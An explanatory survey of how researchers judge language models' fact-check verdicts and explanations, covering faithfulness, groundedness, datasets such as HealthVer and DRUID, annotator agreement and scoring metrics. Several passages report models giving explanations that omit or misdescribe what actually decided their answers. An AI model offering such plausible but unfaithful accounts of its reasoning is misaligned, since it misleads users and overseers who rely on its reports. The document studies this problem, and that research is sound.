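# Measuring whether language models' fact-check explanations are faithful and their verdicts match human ones

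## What is measured when a model explains a fact-check

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a claim is true. *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) describes the usual system as a chain of four tasks: finding claims worth checking, retrieving evidence, predicting a verdict and generating an explanation. A large language model can do the last two in a single reply. Given a claim and some passages of text, it returns a verdict, such as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and a few sentences of explanation.

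A model's fact-check is hard to judge because its verdict and explanation can fail independently. The verdict can match the human fact-checkers' verdict while the explanation misreports the evidence. Even an explanation that reports the evidence accurately can omit what led the model to its verdict.

### One claim and two passages

Take an invented claim: "The Alder bridge has halved the morning commute." Two passages serve as evidence. According to a council press release, the average morning journey fell from 40 minutes to 20 in the month after the bridge opened. A university survey made a year later put the average at 34 minutes. Human fact-checkers labelled the claim refuted, since the gain did not last, and a dataset built on their work treats that label as correct. It is the gold label. A model reads the claim and both passages, returns "refuted", and adds:

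> The council reported journeys of 20 minutes in the first month, but a later survey found an average of 34 minutes, so the bridge has not halved the commute.

The set-up follows one used by Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*. They gave models a claim with two or three passages that could agree or conflict, and had them produce a verdict and then explain the sources of uncertainty in it.

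Researchers put five questions to a reply of this kind:

- Does the verdict match the gold label? (verdict agreement)
- Does the explanation fit the model's own verdict?
- Does the evidence support what the explanation states? (groundedness)
- Does the explanation reflect what in fact drove the model to its verdict? (faithfulness)
- Do people find the explanation convincing and sensible? (plausibility)

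The reply about the bridge does well on four of them. Whether it is faithful, nobody can tell by reading it.

### Forms of explanation

The bridge explanation is free text, the form that most of the fact-checking studies examine. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also covers two other forms.

A highlight explanation marks the parts of the input that most influenced the prediction. One way to find them is to delete or mask a word and measure how much the output changes. For the bridge, the highlights might be "halved", "20" and "34". Isolated words are often hard to interpret, so some methods link a stretch of the claim to a stretch of the evidence. Sun illustrates this with a claim about the Rodney King riots from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. Single highlights such as "California" and "USA" don't make the reasoning clear,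 but the linked pair "the most populous county in the USA" and "Los Angeles County" shows the step that decides the verdict.

The other form is chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. An explanation written after the verdict cannot have produced that verdict, though it can still describe the cause correctly. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, distinguish causal faithfulness (the verdict depends on the written reasoning) from explanatory faithfulness (the text describes the decision accurately). Only reasoning written before the answer can be causally faithful. Writing the steps first does not guarantee either kind, since the model may still answer on other grounds.

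### Where the verdict, the explanation and the evidence part

Suppose the model had used only the council's figures and wrongly returned "supported", explaining that journeys fell by half, from 40 minutes to 20. Although the verdict is wrong, the explanation fits it, cites figures that are in the evidence, would seem acceptable to many readers, and may accurately describe how the model reached it.

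The opposite case, in which a model reaches the right verdict through different reasoning, is common. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) gave three models 84 false health claims, each with the scientific study it misrepresents, and compared the models' reasoning with that of expert reviewers. With the full study and detailed instructions, GPT-5 returned the expected verdict in 74.6% of runs, but its reasoning matched the experts' for only 32.1% of the claims. The figures were 73.4% and 15.5% for Qwen3-32B, and 44.6% and 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. Reasoning that differed from the experts' was often still sound, so matching a human's reasons is a stricter requirement than having good ones. When the researchers split each explanation into separate lines of argument, 19.0% of GPT-5's 158 lines matched an expert's, and another 62.7% passed checks that they were based on the study,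 relevant to the claim and sufficient for the verdict.

A correct verdict reveals little about how a model used the evidence. In the same experiment, all three models gave the expected verdict more often without the study than with the full study, over three runs in each condition. Without the study, GPT-5 gave the expected verdict 84.9% of the time, Qwen3-32B 82.1% and Claude Opus 4.7 76.6%. Every claim in the set was false, so a model that tended to answer "incorrect" would score well, and the published reviews may also have been in the models' training data.

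If the verdict stays "refuted" but the explanation changes to "Average morning journeys fell from 40 minutes to 20 after the bridge opened," the evidence supports every word of the explanation. However, a reader who saw only that sentence would expect the opposite verdict. *REFLEX* (Kong, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes explanations that start with facts but go on to contradict the verdict or confidently make things up, and warns that such text can mislead people even when the verdict is correct.

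Researchers can detect this mismatch automatically with an inference model, a separate model that classifies the relation between two texts, a premise and a hypothesis. The relation is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral otherwise. Sun and colleagues used the explanation as the premise and turned the verdict into a hypothesis of the form "The claim is refuted by the evidence". Their score for label-explanation entailment is the share of explanations for which the inference model returned entailment. The score doesn't use the gold label, so an explanation that matches a wrong verdict still passes. An explanation that only restated the verdict would presumably pass too.

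Groundedness compares the explanation with the evidence. Suppose the explanation reads: "A survey of 5,000 drivers a year later found an average of 34 minutes, so the bridge has not halved the commute." The verdict is right and the explanation fits it, but neither passage mentions 5,000 drivers. If anything, the invented number makes the sentence more persuasive. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?*, call this an extrinsic error because it adds something absent from the source. An intrinsic error misstates what the source does contain, for example by giving 34 minutes as the figure for the first month. In their example, a list of political jokes is falsely credited to the comedian Jeff Foxworthy, and the evidence traces it to a man named Fritz Edmunds. An explanation that credits "Fritz Foxworthy" makes an intrinsic error, while one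 that credits Elon Musk makes an extrinsic error.

Kim and colleagues also count irrelevant evidence as an error. One example is a remark that Foxworthy is famous for his "redneck" jokes, which appears word for word in the evidence. A total count of the errors on their list therefore measures both groundedness and the quality of the argument.

### Two meanings of "faithful"

Kim and colleagues use "faithful" in their title and define it in a footnote as factual consistency between the explanation and the given evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, instead call an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces the first sense to research on text generation, where it means that the input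 supports the output, and adopts the second for written reasoning. Kong and colleagues mention both senses and use the one concerned with consistency in context. Two fact-checking papers can therefore both report gains in "faithfulness" but measure different properties.

From here on, faithfulness means fidelity to the model, and groundedness means support from the evidence, whatever word a given paper prefers.

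*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) uses a simple example to show why correctness and faithfulness need separate names. A model is given a set of retrieved documents and must name the capital of Germany and cite a source. It answers Berlin and cites a document stating that Berlin is the capital. The model may have taken the answer from that document, or it may have already known the answer and then looked for a document that agreed. The citation is correct in both cases but faithful only in the first, even though the outputs are identical.

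Finding out what decided a verdict therefore requires changing the model's input. In the original bridge example, suppose we delete the word "university" from the second passage and give the model the claim again, and the verdict changes to "supported" every time. This would show that the word decided the original verdict, since the model sided with the later survey only when it was attributed to a university and otherwise sided with the council. The original explanation mentions only minutes. It fits the correct verdict, and the evidence supports each of its statements, but it omits the word that decided the verdict.

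Real models can give explanations that leave out what changed their answer. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from natural language inference. The premise described a man in a black suit playing with his symphony, and the hypothesis was "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral", explaining that not all men are tall. When the researchers changed "a suit" to "a blue suit", the model answered "contradiction", which was reasonable, but its explanation was "A man is not a tall person." The explanation did not mention the colour, even though adding it had changed the answer.

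Siegel and colleagues found a subtler case in a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The text described an older man sweeping the ground while another person entered a building, and the model had to decide whether the man was outdoors. It put 99.8% of its probability on neutral, explaining that he might be sweeping inside. The researchers then added the word "greyish" to describe the building. The model moved 93.8% of its probability to entailment and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. This second explanation is sensible on its own, but comparing it with the first shows that the model had judged the same fact insufficient before "greyish" was added.

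The inserted word might have changed the output only by shifting the model's attention to another part of the text, which would then be the actual reason for the change. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and assume it is rare, but they don't test it. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that tests that edit inputs and compare outputs establish only self-consistency, because they don't examine the model's internal workings, and that an unfaithful explanation can also be self-consistent. This objection limits what passing a test can prove. It does much less to defend an explanation that fails, since they hold that a faithful explanation must be self-consistent.

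A model's explanations can be informative even if some are badly misleading. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps observers, which were also language models, predict its answers to similar questions. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, the explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap between the observers' accuracy without them and perfect prediction. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the groups, it chose to swerve, so the men died both times. The questions concerned medical, financial and moral cases, and the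 rates for fact-checking may differ. Reporting such rates fits a proposal that Jacovi and Goldberg made six years earlier, that researchers treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and a determined critic will always find a counterexample.

### Faithful and convincing

A faithful explanation can also be unconvincing to readers. In the bridge example, if the word "university" decided the verdict, then "Refuted, because the second passage comes from a university" is a faithful explanation. Most readers would consider it a poor one because it doesn't mention journey times. A newspaper reader would trust it less than the polished version, but a developer would learn more from it.

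Jacovi and Goldberg regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst outcome. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. An unconvincing explanation would at least make the judge cautious. They conclude that human ratings should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who could see whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. They also exclude gold labels, because a wrong verdict can have a faithful explanation, as the "supported" verdict on the bridge may well have had.

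An explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful to the model. In a thought experiment, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Because the highlights signal whether the answer is correct, users soon learn to trust the nicer-looking ones and make better decisions, even though the highlights always misrepresent what the model relied on. User studies and faithfulness tests therefore cannot replace each other.

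### Why fact-checkers want to see the work

A verdict alone is of little use to professionals. Warren and colleagues interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents in 2024, and the strongest theme was replication. Interviewees said that readers should be able to retrace a published fact-check, down to the database and the page number. One compared this to being told to "show your work" in a school maths class. They also wanted software to let them open each source and check that it supports the verdict, and to explain why a verdict was uncertain. A Polish fact-checker said that a certainty score alone would make him more sceptical, but that a reason would help, such as a source whose author has often had papers retracted.

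Fact-checkers' own explanations are incomplete records of how they reached a verdict. Several interviewees mentioned instinct, and they acknowledged that a finished article makes the research look more direct than it was. Datasets that use human explanations as the standard for a model's explanations therefore rely on incomplete records.

The interviewees disagreed about faithfulness. Some would welcome an explanation that is easy to follow and pass on to readers, even if it does not describe how the tool really works. An American journalist worried that a tool might be "hallucinating the methodology" and would want a good deal of confidence in it before relying on its explanation. The explanation about journey times would satisfy the first group, but the journalist would want to know about the word "university".

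## The datasets and where their verdicts come from

A gold label can record a judgement of whether a claim is true, or of whether a particular passage supports or contradicts it. Professional fact-checkers label a claim false after looking for the best available evidence, whereas annotators who label a claim refuted have often read a single passage and concluded only that it contradicts the claim. Papers on automated fact-checking tend to use the same words for both kinds of judgement, so readers can easily miss which kind a model has matched.

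*A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) includes an artificial example in which the two judgements differ. The claim is "Geoffrey Hinton is employed by BBC", and one of the evidence passages repeats that sentence. The claim is false, but the passage supports it, so a model that answers "supported" is right about the passage but wrong about whether the claim is true. Likewise, the council's press release about the Alder bridge would, on its own, support the claim in that example, although the fact-checkers had good reason to label the claim refuted.

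High agreement with passage labels is therefore evidence that a model can understand a passage. To agree closely with professional verdicts, it must also have the right evidence, unless it has memorized the published fact-checks from its training data.

### HealthVer

In *Evidence-based Fact-Checking of Health-related Claims*, Sarrouti, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2021) built HealthVer from online claims about COVID-19. They searched Bing for 80 common questions and extracted 1,855 claims by hand from the results, mostly from news articles, blog posts and social media. For each question, they then searched the July 2020 release of a collection of scientific papers and read the abstracts of the ten papers ranked most relevant. They took 738 evidence statements from these abstracts, averaging 38 words each.

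Each label applies to a pair of one claim and one evidence statement. Of the 14,330 pairs, 4,986 are labeled "supports", 3,227 "refutes" and 6,117 "neutral". Each claim appears in almost eight pairs on average, so its labels can conflict. The paper's example is the claim "Vitamin D Lowers Your Risk of COVID-19". The label is "refutes" for a statement that a comparison of 51 countries found no correlation between vitamin D levels and rates of recovery or death. It is "supports" for a statement that people who were probably deficient in vitamin D tested positive more often, with predicted rates of 21.6% against 12.2%.

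Pairs like these make HealthVer useful for studying how a model handles conflict. But HealthVer has no label for the claim and the two statements together, so an experimenter who shows a model both statements at once has to derive one. For the vitamin D claim, none of the three labels describes the combined evidence well. The first label is also questionable, because recovery and death are different outcomes from infection, and a careful reader could have chosen "neutral".

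Three of the paper's authors, who had expertise in processing biomedical text, did the labelling. They spent less than a minute on the average claim-statement pair. If a statement supported one part of a claim and was neutral on the rest, they labelled the pair "supports". For example, a statement that supports the claim "Vitamins C and D may help your immune system fight COVID-19" only for vitamin C would get the gold label "supports". A model that answered "not enough information" and pointed out that vitamin D was missing would be marked wrong, even though its explanation would be accurate.

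Some claim-evidence pairs have no clearly correct label. Sarrouti and colleagues discuss the claim that COVID-19 cases "drop in warm weather, but not much", which they paired with a finding that each additional degree Celsius reduced growth by 13 to 17 cases a day. They note that one annotator might see support, while another might choose "neutral" because it is unclear which cases are falling, or "refutes" because the drop is too small to count.

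HealthVer has one clear advantage over older datasets. Its neutral pairs contain real evidence, usually a sentence that is relevant but doesn't settle the matter, so a model can't recognise them by noticing that the evidence is missing. The HealthVer paper also tests whether the wording of the claims gives the labels away. A model trained on the claims alone reached 50.0% accuracy on the test set, against 80.7% for the same kind of model given the evidence too. The paper concludes that the claims don't contain enough cues for correct classification. However, always answering "neutral" would have scored 39.9%, so the wording seems to carry some information about the labels.

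### DRUID

DRUID, a dataset that Hagström and colleagues released in 2024, has labels for whether claims are true and labels about the passages paired with them. It contains 1,329 claims and 5,490 claim-passage pairs. Most of the claims come from fact-checking sites, including PolitiFact in the United States, Factly in India and FactCheckNI in Northern Ireland. Another 224 come from an earlier dataset on territorial disputes. One of these is "Sapodilla Cay is a territory of Guatemala", which concerns islands that Belize, Honduras and Guatemala all claim. A verdict on whether such a claim is true depends on whose sovereignty one recognises.

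The researchers wanted the kind of evidence a working system would find. For each claim, they fetched the top 20 results from Google and from Bing, cut the pages into chunks of up to 200 words and used a ranking model to score each chunk against the claim. They kept up to 300 words from each of the four best pages and made sure at least two of these passages were older than the claim. They added the summary of the original fact-checking article as a fifth passage.

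This last step means that the evidence sometimes contains the answer. About 17% of the passages are summaries from the original fact-check, and 41% come from some fact-checking site. For example, one claim is that the sister of an Indian religious leader is marrying a Muslim man. It is paired with a passage from a fact-checking article explaining that the photograph in circulation shows an actress and her husband, so a model can return "refuted" just by repeating the article's conclusion.

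Every claim has a verdict of true, half-true or false. Because fact-checking organisations use different scales, the researchers converted each organisation's wording into these three verdicts and dropped the claims that didn't fit. "Misleading" and "flawed reasoning" both became false, which is a substantial change because a claim can be literally accurate and still mislead.

Two crowd workers labelled each passage, first for relevance and then for its stance on the claim. They could choose "supports" or "refutes" if the passage was sufficient to judge the claim. Otherwise, they chose one of four labels for insufficient evidence, depending on whether the passage leaned towards support, leaned towards refutation, pointed both ways or was neutral. Of the 5,399 relevant passages, 2,730 (just over half) were insufficient. About a third of the claims (451) have at least one passage that supports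 them and at least one that refutes them.

### What merging labels removes

Sun and colleagues used DRUID and HealthVer to study explanations of uncertainty, taking 600 instances from each. HealthVer already had three labels, but DRUID had six stance labels, which they merged into "supports", "refutes" and "neutral" to balance the categories.

Such a merge can reasonably be done in at least two ways. One keeps "supports" and "refutes" for sufficient passages and turns everything else into "neutral". The other uses the direction a passage leans. The counts come from Hagström and colleagues.

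| DRUID label | Passages | Merged by sufficiency | Merged by leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| refutes | 1,760 | refutes | refutes |
| insufficient, leans to refuting | 557 | neutral | refutes |
| insufficient, points both ways | 410 | neutral | neutral |
| insufficient, neutral | 1,078 | neutral | neutral |
| insufficient, leans to supporting | 685 | neutral | supports |
| supports | 909 | supports | supports |

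Merging by sufficiency gives 1,760 refuting, 2,730 neutral and 909 supporting passages. Merging by leaning gives a more balanced 2,317, 1,488 and 1,594. The choice changes the gold label of 1,242 passages, or 23% of the relevant ones. On those passages, "not enough information" is correct only if the labels are merged by sufficiency.

Either merge also removes the distinction between conflicting and neutral passages. Suppose one passage reports that the Alder bridge halved journeys from the north of the city but lengthened those from the south, and another gives only the cost of construction. The first contains evidence on both sides and the second is neutral, but after merging they have the same label, so a score based on that label can't show whether a model noticed the conflict. This distinction is the one most worth keeping for research on why models are uncertain. Hagström and colleagues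 also found that dividing the insufficient passages into finer labels improved agreement between annotators.

Researchers make similar compromises with other datasets. To test models across datasets, Sarrouti and colleagues changed the verdict "mixture" to "refutes" and "unproven" to "neutral" in PUBHEALTH, a collection of health claims. A claim with some truth in it therefore counted as refuted. *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification* (2024) left out claims without enough information, which reduced CoVERT, a set of causal health claims from Twitter, from 300 claims to 264.

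Merging verdicts can also make a task look much easier. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which GPT-3 was nearly 70% accurate on PolitiFact claims when the verdicts were reduced to true and false. On the full six-point scale, its accuracy was between 10% and 47%, depending on the verdict.

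### Datasets with claims written for research

FEVER, released in 2018, is the largest of the datasets here, with 185,445 claims. Annotators received a sentence from Wikipedia, wrote claims based on it and then altered those claims to change their meaning. Other annotators checked the results against Wikipedia and labelled them as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The claim about the Rodney King riots and "the most populous county in the USA" is typical. Few people would search for such a statement, which is why Hagström and colleagues classify the dataset as synthetic. Annotators also tend to make claims false in recurring ways, so a model can learn to recognise the alterations without reading the evidence.

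Two later datasets address gaps in FEVER. Its successor e-FEVER adds explanations, but the language model GPT-3 wrote them as summaries of the evidence. Comparing a newer model's explanation with them therefore measures how closely it resembles an older model's explanation rather than a person's. HoVer, from 2020, focuses on "many-hop" claims, which a reader can check only by combining facts from several places.

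SciFact takes a similar approach to scientific claims. Experts wrote its 1,409 claims from sentences in which one paper cites another, and the evidence comes from abstracts. *Robust Claim Verification Through Fact Detection* (2024) points out that the contradicted claims are negations of the originals, whereas HealthVer's refuted claims are ones people really made. *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (2026) describes a more serious flaw, which is that claims labelled "not enough information", roughly a quarter of the dataset, have no annotated evidence. In the usual set-up, the model receives only the annotated sentences, so it can label all of these claims correctly by checking whether the evidence field is blank.

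Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (*Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, 2021) built the dataset now known as AmbiFC from yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine. Crowd workers rewrote the questions as statements with as few changes as possible. For example, "Is sweet Italian sausage the same as mild?" became "Sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild." The evidence for checking that claim is a Wikipedia passage that describes the sweet kind as having added basil. The dataset has 10,897 claims, with labels for whole sections of Wikipedia articles and for individual sentences.

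Many of the claims are ambiguous because the people who typed the questions had no particular article in mind. In 15% of cases, one section of the article supports the claim and another refutes it. For example, the claim that the legal drinking age is 18 is true in the United Kingdom but false in the United States. Because the claim doesn't name a country, more evidence would not resolve the conflict.

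### Datasets with professional verdicts

PolitiFact is the most common source of professional verdicts. LIAR, from 2017, contains 12,800 PolitiFact claims, and LIAR-PLUS adds the justifications from the fact-checkers' articles. These are useful examples of human explanation, but when a model receives one as evidence, its task becomes recognising the conclusion of a finished argument. Hagström and colleagues mark the evidence in LIAR-PLUS as leaked, meaning it includes information from after the claim was made.

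DeVerna and colleagues collected a much larger set, covering PolitiFact's archive from 2007 to October 2024. After they removed items that weren't about truth or that they couldn't process, 24,611 claims remained, from 4,759 speakers and other sources. PolitiFact rates claims on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire", with no verdict for insufficient evidence. The researchers gave models that option anyway, but excluded it from their main averages because they had no gold label to show when it was the right answer.

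AVeriTeC, from 2023, also starts from professional fact-checks but takes its evidence from the web. Of the datasets in Hagström and colleagues' comparison that are drawn entirely from fact-checking articles, it is the only one whose evidence is sufficient, retrieved and free of leaks. It has a separate label for conflicting evidence and cherry-picking, so it keeps some of the detail that a three-label scheme loses.

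The most relevant dataset for explanations is PUBHEALTH, introduced by Kotonya and Toni (2020) in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*. They believed it was the first fact-checking dataset to include journalists' own text as the gold explanation. They filtered its 11,832 claims from an initial 39,301, about 70% of which came from five fact-checking sites. The rest were headlines from news agencies and claims from a site that reviews health journalism. The "explanation" for a headline may only summarise the news story, so the gold texts vary in how much they explain. Most of the claims are false, which again favours a sceptical model.

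Ghafoor and colleagues compared models' reasoning with that of experts on the 84 false claims that make up the MissciPlus test set. The experts' reasoning comes from reviews on the website Health Feedback, and one of the researchers selected the relevant part of each review by hand. Health Feedback is also one of DRUID's sources, so results on the two datasets may not be fully independent.

The main features of these datasets are as follows.

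| Dataset | Claims | Evidence | Labels | Who chose them | Human explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthVer | 1,855 | Statements from COVID-19 abstracts | supports, refutes, neutral | Three of its authors | None |
| DRUID | 1,329 | Web passages, up to five per claim | Claim: true, half-true, false. Passage: six stances | Mostly fact-checkers for claims, crowd workers for passages | Fact-checkers' summaries, used as evidence |
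| FEVER | 185,445 | Introductions of Wikipedia articles | supports, refutes, not enough information | Annotators | None |
| SciFact | 1,409 | Scientific abstracts | supports, refutes, not enough information | Expert annotators | None |
| AmbiFC | 10,897 | Full Wikipedia articles | supported, refuted, neutral | Crowd workers, up to five per section | None |
| PUBHEALTH | 11,832 | Fact-checking and news articles | true, false, mixture, unproven | Mostly fact-checkers and journalists | Journalists' justifications and summaries |
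| PolitiFact archive | 24,611 | PolitiFact's articles | Six points, "True" to "Pants on Fire" | PolitiFact | Full article |
| MissciPlus test set | 84 | The misrepresented study | All incorrect | Expert reviewers | Expert review |

Datasets increasingly take their claims from language models instead of people. *MedFact* (2025) contains 7,409 claims from models' answers to medical questions in Chinese. Another model, DeepSeek-V2.5, split the answers into separate claims, and a filter used criteria such as public interest and likely impact to select those worth checking. MedFact's five labels include "partially supported", which would have suited HealthVer's claims about two vitamins. HealthFC is more traditional, with 750 health claims that began as questions from the public. Medical experts checked them against clinical trials and systematic reviews, so its verdicts are closer than HealthVer's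 to judgements about whether the claims are true.

### How far people agree

Researchers usually report agreement between annotators with a statistic that corrects for luck. Two people who both label most claims "neutral" will often agree even if they never read the evidence. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. If they agree on 78% of items and would agree on 56% by chance, kappa is 0.22 divided by 0.44, or 0.50. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Fleiss's kappa is used for more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, can also be used when some labels are missing.

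Sarrouti and colleagues relabelled 603 of HealthVer's pairs and obtained a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, close to the 0.75 reported for SciFact. DRUID's alpha is 0.71 overall, but it is 0.80 for claims from Factly, 0.53 for the territorial disputes and 0.50 for claims from FactCheckNI. The gold labels for some groups of claims are therefore much less reliable than those for the dataset as a whole.

Agreement among AmbiFC's annotators, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was only 0.361. Two crowd workers read each section, and if they found supporting or refuting evidence, three more read it. Thorne and colleagues counted 63,201 labelling tasks with perfect agreement. In another 20,366 the annotators were divided between "supported" and "neutral", in 10,778 between "refuted" and "neutral", and in 6,248 between "supported" and "refuted". Annotators therefore disagreed more often about whether the evidence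 was sufficient than about whether it supported or refuted the claim.

Carelessness seems to explain little of this. The researchers reviewed about 12,500 of the tasks and found that annotators had broken the guidelines in 3.2% of them, not counting differences of opinion. The difficulty of finding the evidence mattered more, as agreement was 0.522 for the introductions of articles, where information is dense, and lower for later sections.

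HealthVer's 0.76 and AmbiFC's 0.361 were measured under different conditions, so they should not be used to rank the datasets. HealthVer's annotators had written the guidelines, and the figure covers only the labelling of short, already extracted statements. AmbiFC's crowd workers had to search a section of about ten sentences and decide whether it contained any evidence at all. A system that retrieves its own evidence faces a task closer to AmbiFC's, so the lower figure may be the better guide to how often reasonable people would differ about its verdicts.

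Thorne and colleagues used MACE, a program that estimates how reliable each annotator is and weights their answers accordingly, to produce a single gold label for each section. They then discarded the least certain 5% of labels. The resulting labels leave out some of the disagreement among annotators, but a model can still be scored against the full spread of individual answers.

All of these figures describe annotators reading passages, so they provide no direct evidence of how often professional fact-checkers would agree about a claim. Each claim in the PolitiFact archive has one verdict from one organisation, so there is no second verdict to compare it with. Datasets that combine organisations don't solve the problem, because somebody must first decide which verdicts are equivalent. If one organisation calls a claim "misleading" and another calls it "half true", DRUID converts the first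 verdict to false and the second to half-true, even though the two organisations might have agreed on every fact.

### An audit of machine-made labels

Human labels are slow to produce, and many evaluations now have a model supply labels instead. VeriScore, for example, splits a model's answer into separate claims, retrieves ten web search results for each and has a language model decide whether they support the claim. Amatya, Setty and colleagues audited its labels in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026). Two of the researchers independently judged 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's labels.

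Where both annotators gave the same judgement, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" labels. They thought the evidence did support the remaining 35% of claims labelled "unsupported". A score based on these labels would tend to understate a model's accuracy.

The figures cover only 203 claims. The annotators agreed on 78% of the claims they could compare, with a kappa of 0.50, and the audit left out the claims they disagreed on. Those were probably harder, so VeriScore's real error rate could be higher. The overall results also imply that only about 80 of the 203 claims were labeled "unsupported", so the 65% is a rough estimate.

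A claim can be correctly labeled "unsupported" and still be true. The annotators could answer that they couldn't tell from the evidence, and the audit counted that answer as unsupported, as VeriScore does. The label therefore covers both false claims and true ones for which the search found nothing useful. It can also depend on where the system looks. When Amatya and colleagues checked claims from biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web results, the article supported only two fifths of the claims that the web search had supported.

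## Benchmark tests of model verdicts against human verdicts

To measure verdict agreement, researchers give a model a set of claims and calculate its accuracy, which is the share of its verdicts that match the gold labels. Accuracy is hard to interpret on fact-checking datasets because fact-checkers mostly pick claims they suspect are wrong. In *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) describe a test set in which 71.9% of the claims are refuted, so a program that always returned "refuted" would have an accuracy of 71.9%.

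### Accuracy, F1 and kappa

If 90 of 100 claims are false and 10 are true, a model that answers "false" every time has an accuracy of 90%, even though it misses every true claim. Precision and recall, which researchers compute separately for each label, reveal this failure. Precision is the share of the model's uses of a label that are correct. Recall is the share of claims with that gold label to which the model gives it. A model can do very well on one and very badly on the other. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model that DeVerna and colleagues tested, had a precision of 1.00 for "True" because it was always right when it used that label, but it used the label so rarely that its recall rounded to 0.00.

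The F1 score combines the two, and it is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the label "false", the model that always answers "false" has a precision of 0.90, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.95. For "true", its recall is 0 and its F1 counts as 0. Macro F1, the plain average of the two F1 scores, is 0.47. Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected statistic that dataset builders use for annotators, is 0 because the model agrees with the human verdicts on 90% of the claims, the same rate expected by chance.

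Now take a second model that correctly labels 78 of the false claims and 8 of the true ones.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 for "false" | F1 for "true" | Macro F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "false" | 90% | 0.95 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Labels 78 false and 8 true claims correctly | 86% | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.46 |

The second model is clearly more useful, though its accuracy is lower. A real test produced a similar result. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026) tested Qwen 3.5 (9 billion parameters) on 100 AVeriTeC claims, using evidence that human annotators had collected. The model was right on 65.0% of them, while always answering "refuted" would have scored 66%. But its average recall over the four labels was 57.6%, against 25% for the constant answer, so it could tell the labels apart to some extent.

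Raw agreement can also understate how closely a model matches people. In *Fact-check?* (2026), two people and the model Claude each classified 100 replies by the chatbot Grok. Each person agreed with Claude on 74% of the replies, with kappas of 0.60 and 0.61, which imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on only about 35%.

Macro F1 gives a label with seven claims the same weight as one with several hundred, so a few lucky answers on the rare label can move the average. Comparisons between systems can therefore depend on the measure. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on four datasets and found that the order of the two best systems from the 2025 AVeriTeC competition changed with both the dataset and the measure.

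### Near misses and missing answers

PolitiFact rates claims on a six-level scale: "True", "Mostly True", "Half True", "Mostly False", "False" and "Pants on Fire". If PolitiFact rates a claim "False", a model that answers "Mostly False" nearly agrees, while one that answers "True" reverses the verdict. Accuracy, F1 and unweighted kappa count both answers as errors, regardless of how far each is from PolitiFact's rating.

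Weighted kappa separates them:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_ij O_ij) / (Σ w_ij E_ij)

O_ij is the share of claims with gold label i and model label j, E_ij is the share expected by chance, and w_ij is the penalty for that pair of labels. A common choice of penalty is the squared distance, (i − j)², which gives an error of one step a penalty of 1 and a confusion of "True" with "Pants on Fire" a penalty of 25. A simpler measure is the average number of steps between the model's answer and the gold label. The two large PolitiFact studies discussed below report neither measure, so readers can't tell from their scores how many of the models' errors were near misses.

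Some of the model verdicts that differed from the human ones were probably very close to them. In the highest-scoring condition that DeVerna and colleagues tested, the model correctly labelled only 64% of the "Pants on Fire" claims and seems to have labelled most of the others "False". PolitiFact's definitions of the two labels differ only in whether the claim is ridiculous.

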